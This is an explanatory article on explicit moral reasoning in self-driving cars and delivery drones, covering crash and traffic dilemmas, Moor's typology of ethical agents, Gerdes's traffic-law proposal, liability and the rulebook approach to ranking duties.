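# Explicit moral reasoning in self-driving cars and drones

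## Which dilemmas arise, and what it means for a machine to reason about them

Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. The field took shape in the 2000s, between philosophy and engineering, and self-driving cars and autonomous drones have since become its most familiar subjects. A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver, and an autonomous drone flies its route and copes with faults without a pilot at the controls. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, explains why driverless vehicles raise questions that older automation did not. Earlier machines either worked in a separate space, as industrial robots do, or could not damage what was around them. A car in city traffic or a drone over a suburb shares its surroundings with people and property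 it can harm.

Both kinds of vehicle were in daily commercial service by late 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) puts Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in 15 US cities and cites the company's own count of 15 million rides in 2025. Official figures from California's utilities regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Robotaxi au Texas* (Tesla Mag, 2026) counted 1,302 Tesla and 1,297 Waymo cars on the Texas register of automated vehicles on 11 November, though a registered car may not be in service. The Chinese company Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go taxis have reached 30 cities, some of which, like London, are still test sites. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways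 after incidents that included three of them driving into a construction zone, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Zipline claims over one million drone deliveries in the Dallas–Fort Worth area in 2026 (Logupdate Africa, *Drone delivery firm Zipline hits $21.5bn valuation*). Amazon claims to have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in the same year, from 11 bases in ten metropolitan areas (Exame, 2026, *Menos motoristas, mais drones*), and plans to serve nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026 (Greenawalt, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*).

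### Three dilemmas

A dilemma is a situation in which every available action violates some duty or imposes a risk on someone, though it need not be a matter of life and death. Charisi and colleagues use a similar definition from moral philosophy, in which a dilemma is a choice between two options that each go against a common-sense agreement about what is good or bad. A car that drives into a closed construction zone has made an error rather than faced a dilemma, since it could have stayed out.

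The best-known dilemma is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape, and a lever would divert it to a second track, where one person is trapped. Members of the public have answered surveys about car versions of this choice, but researchers disagree about how often anything like it occurs in traffic. In real driving, outcomes are uncertain, more than two manoeuvres are usually possible, and traffic law already forbids some of them. Charisi and colleagues warn against treating the puzzle as the whole task, because even after a society has settled what the right action is, someone must still make sure that the machine performs it.

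Three cases cover most of the ground.

In the obstacle case, a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a two-lane road when something appears 10 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry surface slows the car by about 7 metres per second every second, so it needs roughly 14 metres to stop. If it brakes in its lane, it hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h, even if the brakes act instantly. Parked vehicles block the near side, so the car can only swerve into the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. If the obstacle is a fallen load, the passengers bear most of the danger of staying in lane, whereas a pedestrian would bear nearly all of it.

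The solid-line case is much more ordinary. A cyclist is riding slowly ahead on a road with a solid centre line, which cars may not cross. The car can cross the line to pass with a safe gap, stay in its lane and pass close to the cyclist, or wait and hold up everyone behind it for as long as the road stays narrow. In a variant, an ambulance comes up from behind and the car can clear a path only by crossing the line.

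In the drone case, a delivery drone loses power over a suburb and has perhaps half a minute of controlled descent left. It can reach a busy road, a garden that may or may not be empty, or the glass roof of a warehouse. In a real crash on 1 March, a drone from Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, came down and caught fire in Kemah, Texas, according to Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and a power line was the suspected cause. A drone's design partly determines the outcome before its software has to choose a landing spot. Zipline's 55-pound aircraft carries a parachute. Wing's drones have none and rely on low weight, with the larger model weighing at most 24.3 pounds at take-off. Amazon's drone weighs about 78 pounds empty, so at equal speed it would strike with more than three times the energy of Wing's larger model.

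### Duties, consequences, and doing harm

A duty is something an agent owes to other people or to the law. In the ambulance variant, the car has a duty to keep to its side of the line and a duty to make way for an emergency vehicle. These duties conflict because no available action satisfies both. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose 1930 theory has influenced several machine designs, held that such duties bind an agent unless a weightier one overrides them. On his account the overridden duty still counts, so a car that crosses the line for the ambulance should cross as little as possible and return as soon as it can.

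Consequentialist reasoning judges an action only by its expected results. In the obstacle case, it compares the risk of each action, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking in lane is certain to end in hitting the obstacle at 26 km/h, which counts as 2 units of harm, and that a head-on collision counts as 10. If swerving carries a 30% chance of a head-on collision, its risk is 3, so the car should brake. If the oncoming car is further away and the chance falls to 10%, the risk is 1, so the car should swerve. A modest error in the estimated probability can therefore reverse the decision.

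Deontological reasoning judges an action by whether it respects duties and other people's rights, even when violating them would reduce the total harm. The driver in the oncoming lane has a right to be there and did nothing to create the danger. A deontologist may hold that the car must not transfer the danger to her, and so must brake in its lane at 10% as well as at 30%. The deontologist disagrees with the consequentialist only in the 10% version, which is one reason why a machine's behaviour in most situations is weak evidence of the theory behind it.

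Many deontologists add that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In the drone case, if the drone falls straight down and strikes someone on the road, the power failure caused the harm and the software failed to prevent it. If the drone steers for the garden and strikes someone there, its manoeuvre harmed a person who was otherwise safe. Consequentialists give this distinction no weight of its own. It also fits machines less well than it fits people. A bystander who freezes beside the trolley lever has arguably done nothing. Software that leaves a descent unchanged may have compared that option with the others and selected it, following instructions that engineers wrote months earlier, so it is hard to say that it merely allowed the harm.

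### From sensing to control

Cars and drones turn sensor readings into movement by much the same steps. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, feed perception software that works out where the vehicle is and detects, classifies and tracks the objects around it. Prediction software estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. The planner then generates possible movements and selects one. Each candidate is a trajectory, meaning a planned path together with its timing and speed. A typical planner discards the trajectories that break a hard limit, such as leaving the road, and gives each of the others a cost:

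cost = w₁ × risk + w₂ × rule violations + w₃ × delay + w₄ × discomfort

Engineers set the weights w₁ to w₄ by hand or fit them to data, and the planner selects the trajectory with the lowest cost. Control software converts that trajectory into steering, braking or motor commands. The cycle repeats several times a second. Some developers instead train a single neural network to do most of this at once, and the choices that would otherwise be built into separate modules are then built into the training data and the training objective.

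Moral judgement enters most visibly at the planner, where the ratio of w₁ to w₂ sets how much extra risk to a cyclist the car will accept to avoid one breach of a traffic rule. The earlier steps limit what the planner can do. If the perception software has no category that separates cyclists from motorcyclists, no later step can give cyclists more room than motorcyclists. Designers also decide how confident the software must be before it reports a person ahead, and lowering that threshold reduces the number of missed pedestrians but causes more needless braking. In prediction, they must choose whether to prepare for the worst a pedestrian might do or the most likely. The generation of candidate trajectories sets a less visible limit. If the planner never generates one that crosses the solid line, the car will wait behind the cyclist whatever the weights are. Control leaves the least room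 for moral judgement because the trajectory has already been selected.

Engineers can also place the judgement in a separate component. Charisi and colleagues describe a design by Dennis and others in which a software agent makes discrete decisions above the layers that handle continuous movement. The agent has an ethical policy that ranks abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other parts of the system label each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the agent picks the action that is least unethical under the policy. For the drone above the suburb, it would choose the warehouse roof over the busy road. This depends on correct labelling, so if the system has not detected the person in the garden, the agent would rank the garden as the best place to land.

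### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Whether any of this amounts to moral reasoning depends on how the machine arrives at its action. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 article for general readers by the philosopher James Moor, sets out his classification, which the field still uses. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. Every car is one, and so is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is designed with ethical considerations in mind, typically safety. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when they are close to the ground and cash machines, which must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do the same and also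 has consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) and free will, as a normal adult human does. One machine can belong to several of these kinds.

Automatic emergency braking is an implicit ethical agent. When the sensors show that a collision is imminent, the system brakes. Engineers installed it to protect human life, but the software represents only a distance, a closing speed and a threshold. Amazon's detect-and-avoid system for drones, which Greenawalt describes as monitoring the airspace and making safety decisions in real time, seems to be another example.

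One example of an explicit agent is a car whose planner stores three principles in order of priority: do not endanger anyone, make way for emergency vehicles, do not cross a solid line. When an ambulance is behind it, the car checks each trajectory against all three. It crosses the line if that violates only the third principle, because staying put would violate the second, which has higher priority. If someone is approaching in the other lane, crossing would violate the first principle, so the car stays where it is until the lane clears.

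An implicit agent could behave the same way if its engineers had foreseen the situation and written a routine for sirens. Moor says explicit agents differ because they act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. In practice, an explicit planner can apply its principles to a situation for which nobody wrote a routine. An authority can also reorder the principles without rewriting the rest of the software, and an investigator can look up which principle was overridden.

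The boundary is not sharp, and the cost formula above falls close to it. If a weight stands for harm to a cyclist and the planner uses it to compare trajectories, it represents a moral principle in a thin sense. The same number would not represent a moral principle if engineers had tuned it only to make the car drive smoothly.

Designers can either program moral principles in advance (the top-down approach) or have the machine learn from examples which actions are better (the bottom-up approach). According to Charisi and colleagues, programmed rules have an advantage in limited domains with predictable situations, because engineers can then verify the system before anyone uses it. But abstract moral guidelines are hard to translate into terms a machine can check against its sensor readings. For example, "Leave the cyclist enough room" has to become a number of metres, and a single number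 cannot capture everything a considerate driver means by "enough".

Moor argues that a machine does not need consciousness to do ethics, just as a chess program plays well without being aware of anything. What matters, in his view, is that the machine receives the necessary information and processes it acceptably. He considers its lack of common sense a more serious objection, probably the most serious one to the whole enterprise. Charisi and colleagues illustrate this with the Cake or Death puzzle, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical act is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No human would hesitate, but a machine cannot answer unless someone has supplied the answer. Moor suggests that explicit agents might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. Driving involves a narrower range of tasks than life in general, although public roads are hardly the well-defined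 environment in which he expected computers to work best.

Moor suggests testing such a machine's competence by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify them. He prefers asking for justifications because people often disagree about ethics. This works only if the justification reflects what actually produced the decision. He also separates competence from permission. A robot might be perfectly able to choose someone's next meal, but that person could still have good reason to want to choose it herself.

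## Whether a vehicle needs moral reasoning of its own

Most machines behave acceptably without moral reasoning. A cash machine pays out only for a valid card and PIN, and its designers settled the moral questions before anyone used it. Anyone who wants a car or drone to reason explicitly about duties has to show why its designers cannot settle the moral questions in advance. The usual argument has three premises: duties conflict, designers cannot foresee every conflict, and people can inspect and correct a principle that the machine represents.

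### The case for explicit reasoning

Duties can conflict. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) give the example of a care robot that must choose between protecting a patient's health and respecting the patient's wishes about medicine. A car faces the same kind of conflict when it can only make way for an ambulance by crossing a solid line.

A complicated environment is not enough to establish the premise about foresight. A control system may run a very complex automated factory, but if the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks in, its designers can write that rule in full, though recognising the person may be difficult. Cave and colleagues use the term "moral complexity" only for cases where ethicists cannot state a general rule specific enough to act on and the situations vary too much to list in advance. Public roads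 plausibly meet both conditions. For example, how far a car may cross a solid line depends on visibility, the speed of oncoming traffic, what is blocking the lane and the software's confidence in its assessment of each.

The third premise concerns what happens after a decision. People ask each other for reasons, dispute them, and demand an apology or compensation when the reasons are bad. Cave and colleagues argue that a machine fits into this practice better if it can report which value it put first, provided the report reflects at least some of the processing behind the decision.

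Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, develop the same premise by comparing two ways of building a driving system. In deep learning, engineers train a neural network on large amounts of data. In a symbolic system, they write explicit models of objects, physical laws and goals, and the software reasons from those. They argue that deep learning adapts poorly to situations outside its training data, and that its opacity makes it hard to trace an error or remove the effect of a bad training example, which weakens human control. Attackers can also fool it with changes to road signs too slight for people to notice, and it can reproduce biases in its data, for instance by detecting darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably. These problems give people less reason to trust it.

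A symbolic system can hold its ethical goals in a separate function that regulators can examine. But it is poor at recognising things in camera images, experts must write and maintain its rules by hand, and it may need to make more inferences than the available computing power allows. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, with deep learning for perception and prediction and a symbolic layer for planning and ethical goals.

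Their comparison is mostly conceptual. Their main example of deep learning is GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, which they describe as generating video of driving scenes. Its faults therefore reveal little about how a learned driver would handle conflicting duties. Their symbolic example is a planner by van der Ploeg and colleagues that handled 309 variations of four simulated situations. This is evidence that the planner is robust and fast, but it could still resolve moral conflicts badly.

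Even if all three premises hold, a capacity for moral reasoning does not guarantee good decisions, as Cave and colleagues point out, and simpler safeguards may achieve as much. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, raises a further doubt about machines that learn their principles from data. He agrees that implicit agents adapt poorly to unforeseen situations, but he cites the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell in advance whether any given program will finish. He argues that a machine that checks each new action against all its earlier moral commitments might never reach an answer. This is less of a problem for a vehicle, whose planner can compare a limited set of trajectories and take the best one found when time runs out. Such a planner always produces an action, though not always a good one.

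### Gerdes's proposal: the law has already decided

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, accepts that duties conflict but denies that the car must resolve the conflict itself. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he says his work with Ford grew out of the company's policy of always following the law and the question of whether that policy applies to automated driving. The resulting paper, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* by D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), treats traffic law and the court decisions around it as a social contract. On this view, a car that keeps to the contract meets both its ethical and legal obligations, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". Not all legal scholars agree. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) argues that the law should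 regulate these dilemmas.

Much of the proposal relies on US courts already excusing some breaches of the traffic code. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the court held that leaving one's lane is no offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. More generally, a driver can plead necessity by admitting the breach but showing that there was no reasonable alternative. As a California judge wrote in 1987, nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In Florida, the defence requires that the danger was real and imminent, that the driver did not intentionally cause it, and that the harm avoided outweighs the harm done.

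D'Amato and colleagues turn this law into four principles:

- The car keeps its duty of care (the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others) to every road user, and never breaches the duty it owes one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It sets a traffic rule aside only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would do greater harm, and the breach violates no duty to anyone else.
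- In all other cases it obeys explicit traffic rules.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "when safe to do so", it may choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving if they carry no unreasonable risk.

The planner applies the principles using distances around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user, which varies with speed, road surface and whether that user is a pedestrian or a vehicle. The collision envelope is roughly the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. Only a predicted breach of the collision envelope counts as an imminent collision and permits the car to break a traffic rule.

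Suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian. If the oncoming lane is empty, the self-driving car may cross the line, provided it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the planned movement. If swerving would bring an oncoming car inside the duty-of-care envelope, the self-driving car must brake as hard as it can in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues contrast this deontological answer with the view they attribute to Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, that the car should minimise overall harm.

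This proposal has practical advantages. The planner does not have to predict injuries several seconds ahead or compare the worth of two people, and the crash does not involve anyone new. But the planner still has to represent duties. By Moor's definition, a planner that checks trajectories against duties in a fixed order is arguably an explicit ethical agent, so the proposal mainly removes the need to weigh one person's harm against another's.

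### What traffic law leaves undecided

In the version of the obstacle case with a 10% chance of a head-on collision, consequentialist reasoning favoured the swerve. Under the traffic-law proposal, the answer depends on how wide the engineers make the duty-of-care envelope. The law uses words such as "reasonable" and "prudent", which the engineers must convert into a distance in metres. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too wide an envelope would rule out evasive manoeuvres that could prevent a crash. Whoever sets the width therefore trades the pedestrian's safety against the oncoming driver's, as a planner that compares risks would, but earlier and less visibly.

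The proposal also counts any collision as harm, whatever its severity. If the car could miss the pedestrian by clipping the oncoming car's mirror, it would have to hit the pedestrian. It is also unclear whether the car may scrape an empty van parked on the near side to save someone's life, because the paper's general rule forbids the planner to bring new "actors and/or objects" into the envelope, but its requirements for imminent collisions mention only actors and road users. If two pedestrians step out from opposite sides, both are already in danger, so a ban on endangering someone new does not help the car choose between them.

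The more ordinary cases are no easier. A car behind a slow cyclist at a solid line faces no imminent collision, so it must wait unless local law lets it cross the line to pass an obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues would count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction, but a moving cyclist is less clearly one. When the ambulance arrives, two traffic rules conflict with no crash imminent, and the car can resolve the conflict only if the traffic code ranks them.

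MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) describes three everyday conflicts on which Britain's Law Commission asked for comments: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit and edging through pedestrians. For speeding, the Commission favoured something close to the tolerance police already apply (10% of the limit plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone). D'Amato and colleagues would allow no margin, because an absolute limit is explicit and human drivers' habits don't excuse breaking it. Edging through pedestrians is harder to fit into their scheme, because a car that never brings a person inside its envelope might never get through a crowd.

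They accept that strict obedience may slow traffic, and they want developers who think a rule is pointless to take it up with regulators. This is an advantage, because officials could then change how the cars drive by changing the traffic code. But obeying road law does not help the drone falling over a suburb, because road law has no rule for choosing between a garden and a warehouse roof. A drone without power may endanger someone new wherever it lands.

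### Whether trolley cases matter

D'Amato and colleagues expect such emergencies to be extremely rare, and other critics regard the whole trolley debate as a distraction. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 238 academic articles on the ethics of these vehicles and found that more than half mentioned the trolley problem. According to other objections collected in the review, trolley cases treat the outcome of each action as known, whereas a car has only probabilities. They also assume, oddly, that the car has enough control to choose whom to hit but not enough to avoid a crash. Finally, they assume that the car makes an explicit choice between two options, which not every driving system does.

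These objections are strongest against the stylised version. Martinho and colleagues also discuss weaker cases, such as a bus that veers into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. The choice is about who bears slightly more risk, so it doesn't require certainty about the outcome. Rarity is also a weaker objection for a large fleet than for one driver. If such a case arose once in ten million rides, Waymo's cars in California alone would meet one about every 28 weeks at their September 2026 rate.

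Everyday driving, as well as crashes, involves moral choices. If a fleet of cars passes cyclists at 1 metre instead of 1.5, it saves other people a little time but puts each cyclist at slightly more risk, thousands of times a day. Designers have to choose a gap, so they must also decide how to spread the risk. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) cites work suggesting that a focus on crashes can draw attention away from these decisions.

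Tolmeijer and colleagues also suspect that the debate gives the public false expectations. In November 2021 they showed 406 people eight crash dilemmas each. Unlike the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered millions of choices between two crash outcomes, their survey offered "no preference" as an answer, and participants chose it 18.9% of the time. In 62.5% of answers, participants wanted the car to swerve, which spared the pedestrians but put its passengers at risk, and in 18.6% they wanted it to continue. About half of the participants had a 15-second limit, and they chose to swerve slightly more often than the rest (64% against 61%). Whether people saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer made no significant difference.

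The participants then rated how likely they were to use an autonomous car, first after reading descriptions that stressed crashes, and again after reading descriptions that stressed benefits and compared the crashes with those of human drivers. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 to 0.69. Everyone read the descriptions in this order, which may account for some of the rise. The survey is good evidence that small changes in a question alter people's answers, but weaker evidence that trolley cases distort expectations, because it did not compare people who had followed the debate with people who had not.

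### What manufacturers have said

Companies have written far less about dilemmas than academics have. Martinho and colleagues examined 86 business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that held permits to test autonomous vehicles in California in June 2020. None of the reports discussed a trolley case as academics describe it. Safety and cybersecurity came up in more companies' reports than any other ethical issue, and fairness came up in none.

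The reports concede that crashes will happen. Toyota's, for example, says that no automated system is likely to prevent them entirely. But they describe extreme situations as "edge cases" and propose technical remedies, such as simulation, better sensors and lower speeds where something blocks the view. A document from Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology company, says a car should pass a parked vehicle slowly enough that a child stepping out from behind it would not be hurt. This is sound engineering, but it is also a moral decision because it puts the child's safety ahead of the passengers' time.

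Nuro came closest to describing a dilemma when it wrote in its 2018 report that, in an unavoidable collision, its delivery vehicle could put people and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. This priority is uncontroversial when the contents are groceries. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies seem to design for the lowest risk of liability. They also note that firms write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, so engineers may have considered subjects that the reports leave out.

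The 2022 paper by Gerdes and his Ford collaborators is much more direct, since it states what the car should do when the only way to miss a pedestrian is to swerve towards an oncoming car. But it is a proposal in a law journal and does not commit Ford to anything. In an undated company article, *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"*, Karl Iagnemma, as president of Aptiv's autonomous driving business, also accepted that a car must sometimes break traffic rules to be safe. He recommended a decision system that developers could adapt to another country without rewriting or retraining it.

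### Risks of explicit agents

A car that can break a traffic rule to prevent a crash can also break one by mistake. If its sensors detect a pedestrian who is not there, it may swerve across the centre line, whereas a car that never leaves its lane would only brake needlessly. Cave and colleagues list several sources of such errors: the machine may reason correctly from false information, the effects of its actions may be too complex to compute, or its developers may have supplied flawed principles or examples. A large manufacturer would repeat even a minor error across its whole fleet, whereas one driver's bad habit endangers only the people nearby. Machines also fail in circumstances where people would not, which makes their failures harder to anticipate.

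Someone could also alter the machine to do harm. Cave and colleagues cite an argument by Vanderelst and Winfield that ethical reasoning may be especially vulnerable to this. Reversing the sign of the risk weight in the planner's cost formula would make the software select the most dangerous trajectory it could find. But the same change would corrupt an ordinary collision-avoidance system, so leaving out moral principles offers little protection. Cave and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that ethical reasoning might make some systems more resilient. Machines that give reasons pose a more specific danger, because a corrupted one could produce persuasive justifications for what it does.

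They also discuss three less immediate risks. A machine used worldwide may impose one set of values on people who hold others, which is worse if, as Ross thought, some conflicts between duties have no single correct resolution. People may lose some of their moral agency by handing decisions to machines. Machines might also one day have moral claims of their own, although there is little reason to expect this of a planner that only ranks trajectories.

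### The liability argument

Explicit reasoning may also make it harder to say who should pay for an injury. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) starts from Moor's definition, under which a machine implicitly meets any expectation that it lacks the ability to violate. A toaster, for example, is expected not to electrocute anyone. If it does, it has malfunctioned, and the injured person can rely on product liability law, which holds makers responsible for defects.

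An explicit agent decides for itself how to meet expectations, so one bad outcome no longer proves a defect. Suppose a robotic floor cleaner can reason about accidents and still pushes a toddler down the stairs. It may have had a good excuse, or it may have chosen badly. Its maker could have promised only that it would always take certain considerations into account, not that such an accident would never happen. The legal question is then whether the machine took due care, similar to the question courts ask about people.

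Product liability law was not designed to answer that question, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues expect cases where victims cannot prove a defect. Legislators could cover these cases with strict liability, under which someone pays whether or not anyone can show what went wrong. But this might discourage companies from developing explicit agents. It would also give them little reason to be open about their technology, since a court would not need to examine how the machine reached its decision. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues therefore want new legal principles that address the machine's decision-making directly.

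The argument applies to fewer vehicles than it first appears to. Moor defines explicit agents by their internal reasoning, whereas Dyrkolbotn and colleagues define them by their observable behaviour. They count a machine as explicit only if a theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory and nobody can guarantee that it will comply. A planner that applies fixed priorities in a fully predictable way is implicit by this test, even though it represents moral principles and would be explicit by Moor's. If it drives into the oncoming lane against its priorities, that is a defect like the toaster's. A learned driving system whose behaviour fits no ethical theory is not explicit either, yet its maker cannot guarantee what it will do. The difficulty over liability therefore comes from unpredictability, which a vehicle can have whether or not it represents any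 duties.

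## Ranking duties: rulebooks for cars and ethical policies for drones

A planner with a fixed order of priorities is predictable because it follows the higher duty whenever two conflict. The main way to write such an order for cars is the rulebook, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, an Aptiv company, and used rulebooks in its self-driving cars. Developers can write one rulebook for rules that hold everywhere and extend it for each country. Aptiv's Karl Iagnemma recommended this kind of adaptability. For drones, the computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues developed a simpler ranking called the ethical policy.

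### How a rulebook compares outcomes

Censi and colleagues define an outcome as the complete course of an episode, including the movements of the car and of everyone around it. A rule r gives each outcome x a score r(x) of zero or more. Zero means x complies fully, and a higher score means a worse violation.

How violations of a rule are scored matters most when the car has to break it. Suppose a rule for a 45 km/h limit scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. Once the car has exceeded the limit, this rule gives it no reason to slow down. If the score is the number of seconds above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed, the car will speed as briefly and as little as it can. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as possible.

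A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order. The order is a preorder, which means that priorities carry over (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C) but need not cover every pair. One rule can rank above another, two rules can share a rank, or the rulebook can leave them incomparable. The priorities among rules then produce an ordering of outcomes:

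x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, there is a higher-priority rule on which x scores better than y.

For one outcome to rank above another, an advantage on a more important rule must make up for each of its disadvantages. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, this gives a lexicographic ordering, like that of words in a dictionary. The top rule determines which outcome is better, and the second rule matters only when two outcomes tie on the first. If all the rules share one rank, engineers may combine them into a weighted sum, much like the cost function in a typical planner.

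That typical planner discards any trajectory that breaks a hard limit, so in a dilemma it may have nothing left to choose from. Censi and colleagues therefore use no concept of infeasibility. When every possible outcome is terrible, the car must still choose the least terrible one. A trajectory that leaves the road scores very badly on an important rule but remains available. With a finite list of candidates, there is always at least one that no other candidate beats. The drawback is that a rulebook cannot forbid anything absolutely. Someone who believes that a car must never deliberately drive at a person can put that rule at the top, but the car will still break it if every alternative breaks it more severely.

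### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate partial priorities with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. They simplify three of the rules to a score of 0 or 1, and the fourth measures path length.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays in lane, where the obstacle blocks it | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
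| b: passes close to the obstacle, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the lane boundary and passes with a safe gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d: does the same on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Censi and colleagues' first rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and no priority between those two. Trajectory a loses to all the others because its advantages in lane keeping and path length cannot make up for being blocked. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise scores the same. But b is incomparable with c and d because it is better on lane keeping and worse on clearance. The car may therefore choose b or c, and they regard this freedom as useful when whoever wrote the rulebook does not mind which it takes.

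Adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance determines which path the car takes. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues also ran both versions on the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle and a clearance score that grew as the gap shrank. The planned path stayed inside the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did.

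The solid-line case is similar, except that the car can also wait. It shows how easily a ranking can exclude waiting. If the blockage rule ranks highest, waiting behind an abandoned van comes last, which seems right. But if that rule also counted a slow cyclist as an obstacle, the car would never wait behind one, even on a bend where both ways of passing are dangerous, unless a safety rule ranked higher.

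Developers can extend a rulebook in three ways without reversing any of its existing strict preferences. They can add a priority between two rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others. This lets an authority publish a partial rulebook and leave manufacturers to complete it. But a new legal duty will rarely belong at the bottom, and inserting it higher up can reverse earlier preferences, so engineers would have to check the car's behaviour again. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

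### Whether a car may accept more harm to avoid fault

Rulebooks can also rank collisions by who is to blame. In the simplest version of the obstacle case, a car cannot stop in time and the oncoming lane is empty. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane, so the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is approaching in the oncoming lane, both trajectories end in a collision. For this case, Censi and colleagues split the collision rule into "collision at fault", which covers crashes for which the car would be to blame, and the lower-ranked "collision caused by others". The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

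They tested this by presenting the planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could slow by at most 3.5 m/s each second, so it could not avoid a crash. On these figures, it would still be moving at about 4 m/s, or 15 km/h, when it hit the vehicle in its own lane. The collision score was the car's expected speed on impact. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the other lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When fault ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road, which made the impact faster but meant the car was not at fault.

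Censi and colleagues claim that their fault example "fully captures" responsibility-sensitive safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. The model specifies how a car must behave so that it never causes a crash, for example by keeping enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The two collision rules express the model's central idea, that avoiding blame for a crash comes first, but they don't include safe distances. A planner needs these or something similar to work out who would be at fault.

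The 2019 paper shows that a rulebook can put fault first but does not argue that it should. The moral case for doing so is the deontological objection to transferring danger to the oncoming driver, and the traffic-law proposal of D'Amato and colleagues leads to the same answer. The practical argument is that drivers can anticipate each other only if everyone mostly stays in lane, and a car that swerves whenever its software predicts a milder crash is harder to anticipate.

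A consequentialist would reply that being at fault is not itself a harm. Under a strict ranking, no reduction in harm can justify a collision for which the car is to blame. As under the traffic-law proposal, the car would hit a child who ran into the road rather than scrape an oncoming van, because it would probably be at fault only for the scrape. This ranking protects the manufacturer from liability better than it protects people on the road. Fault is also hard to compute, because the planner has to apply an engineer's definition of it in a fraction of a second, while a court may take months to decide who caused a crash.

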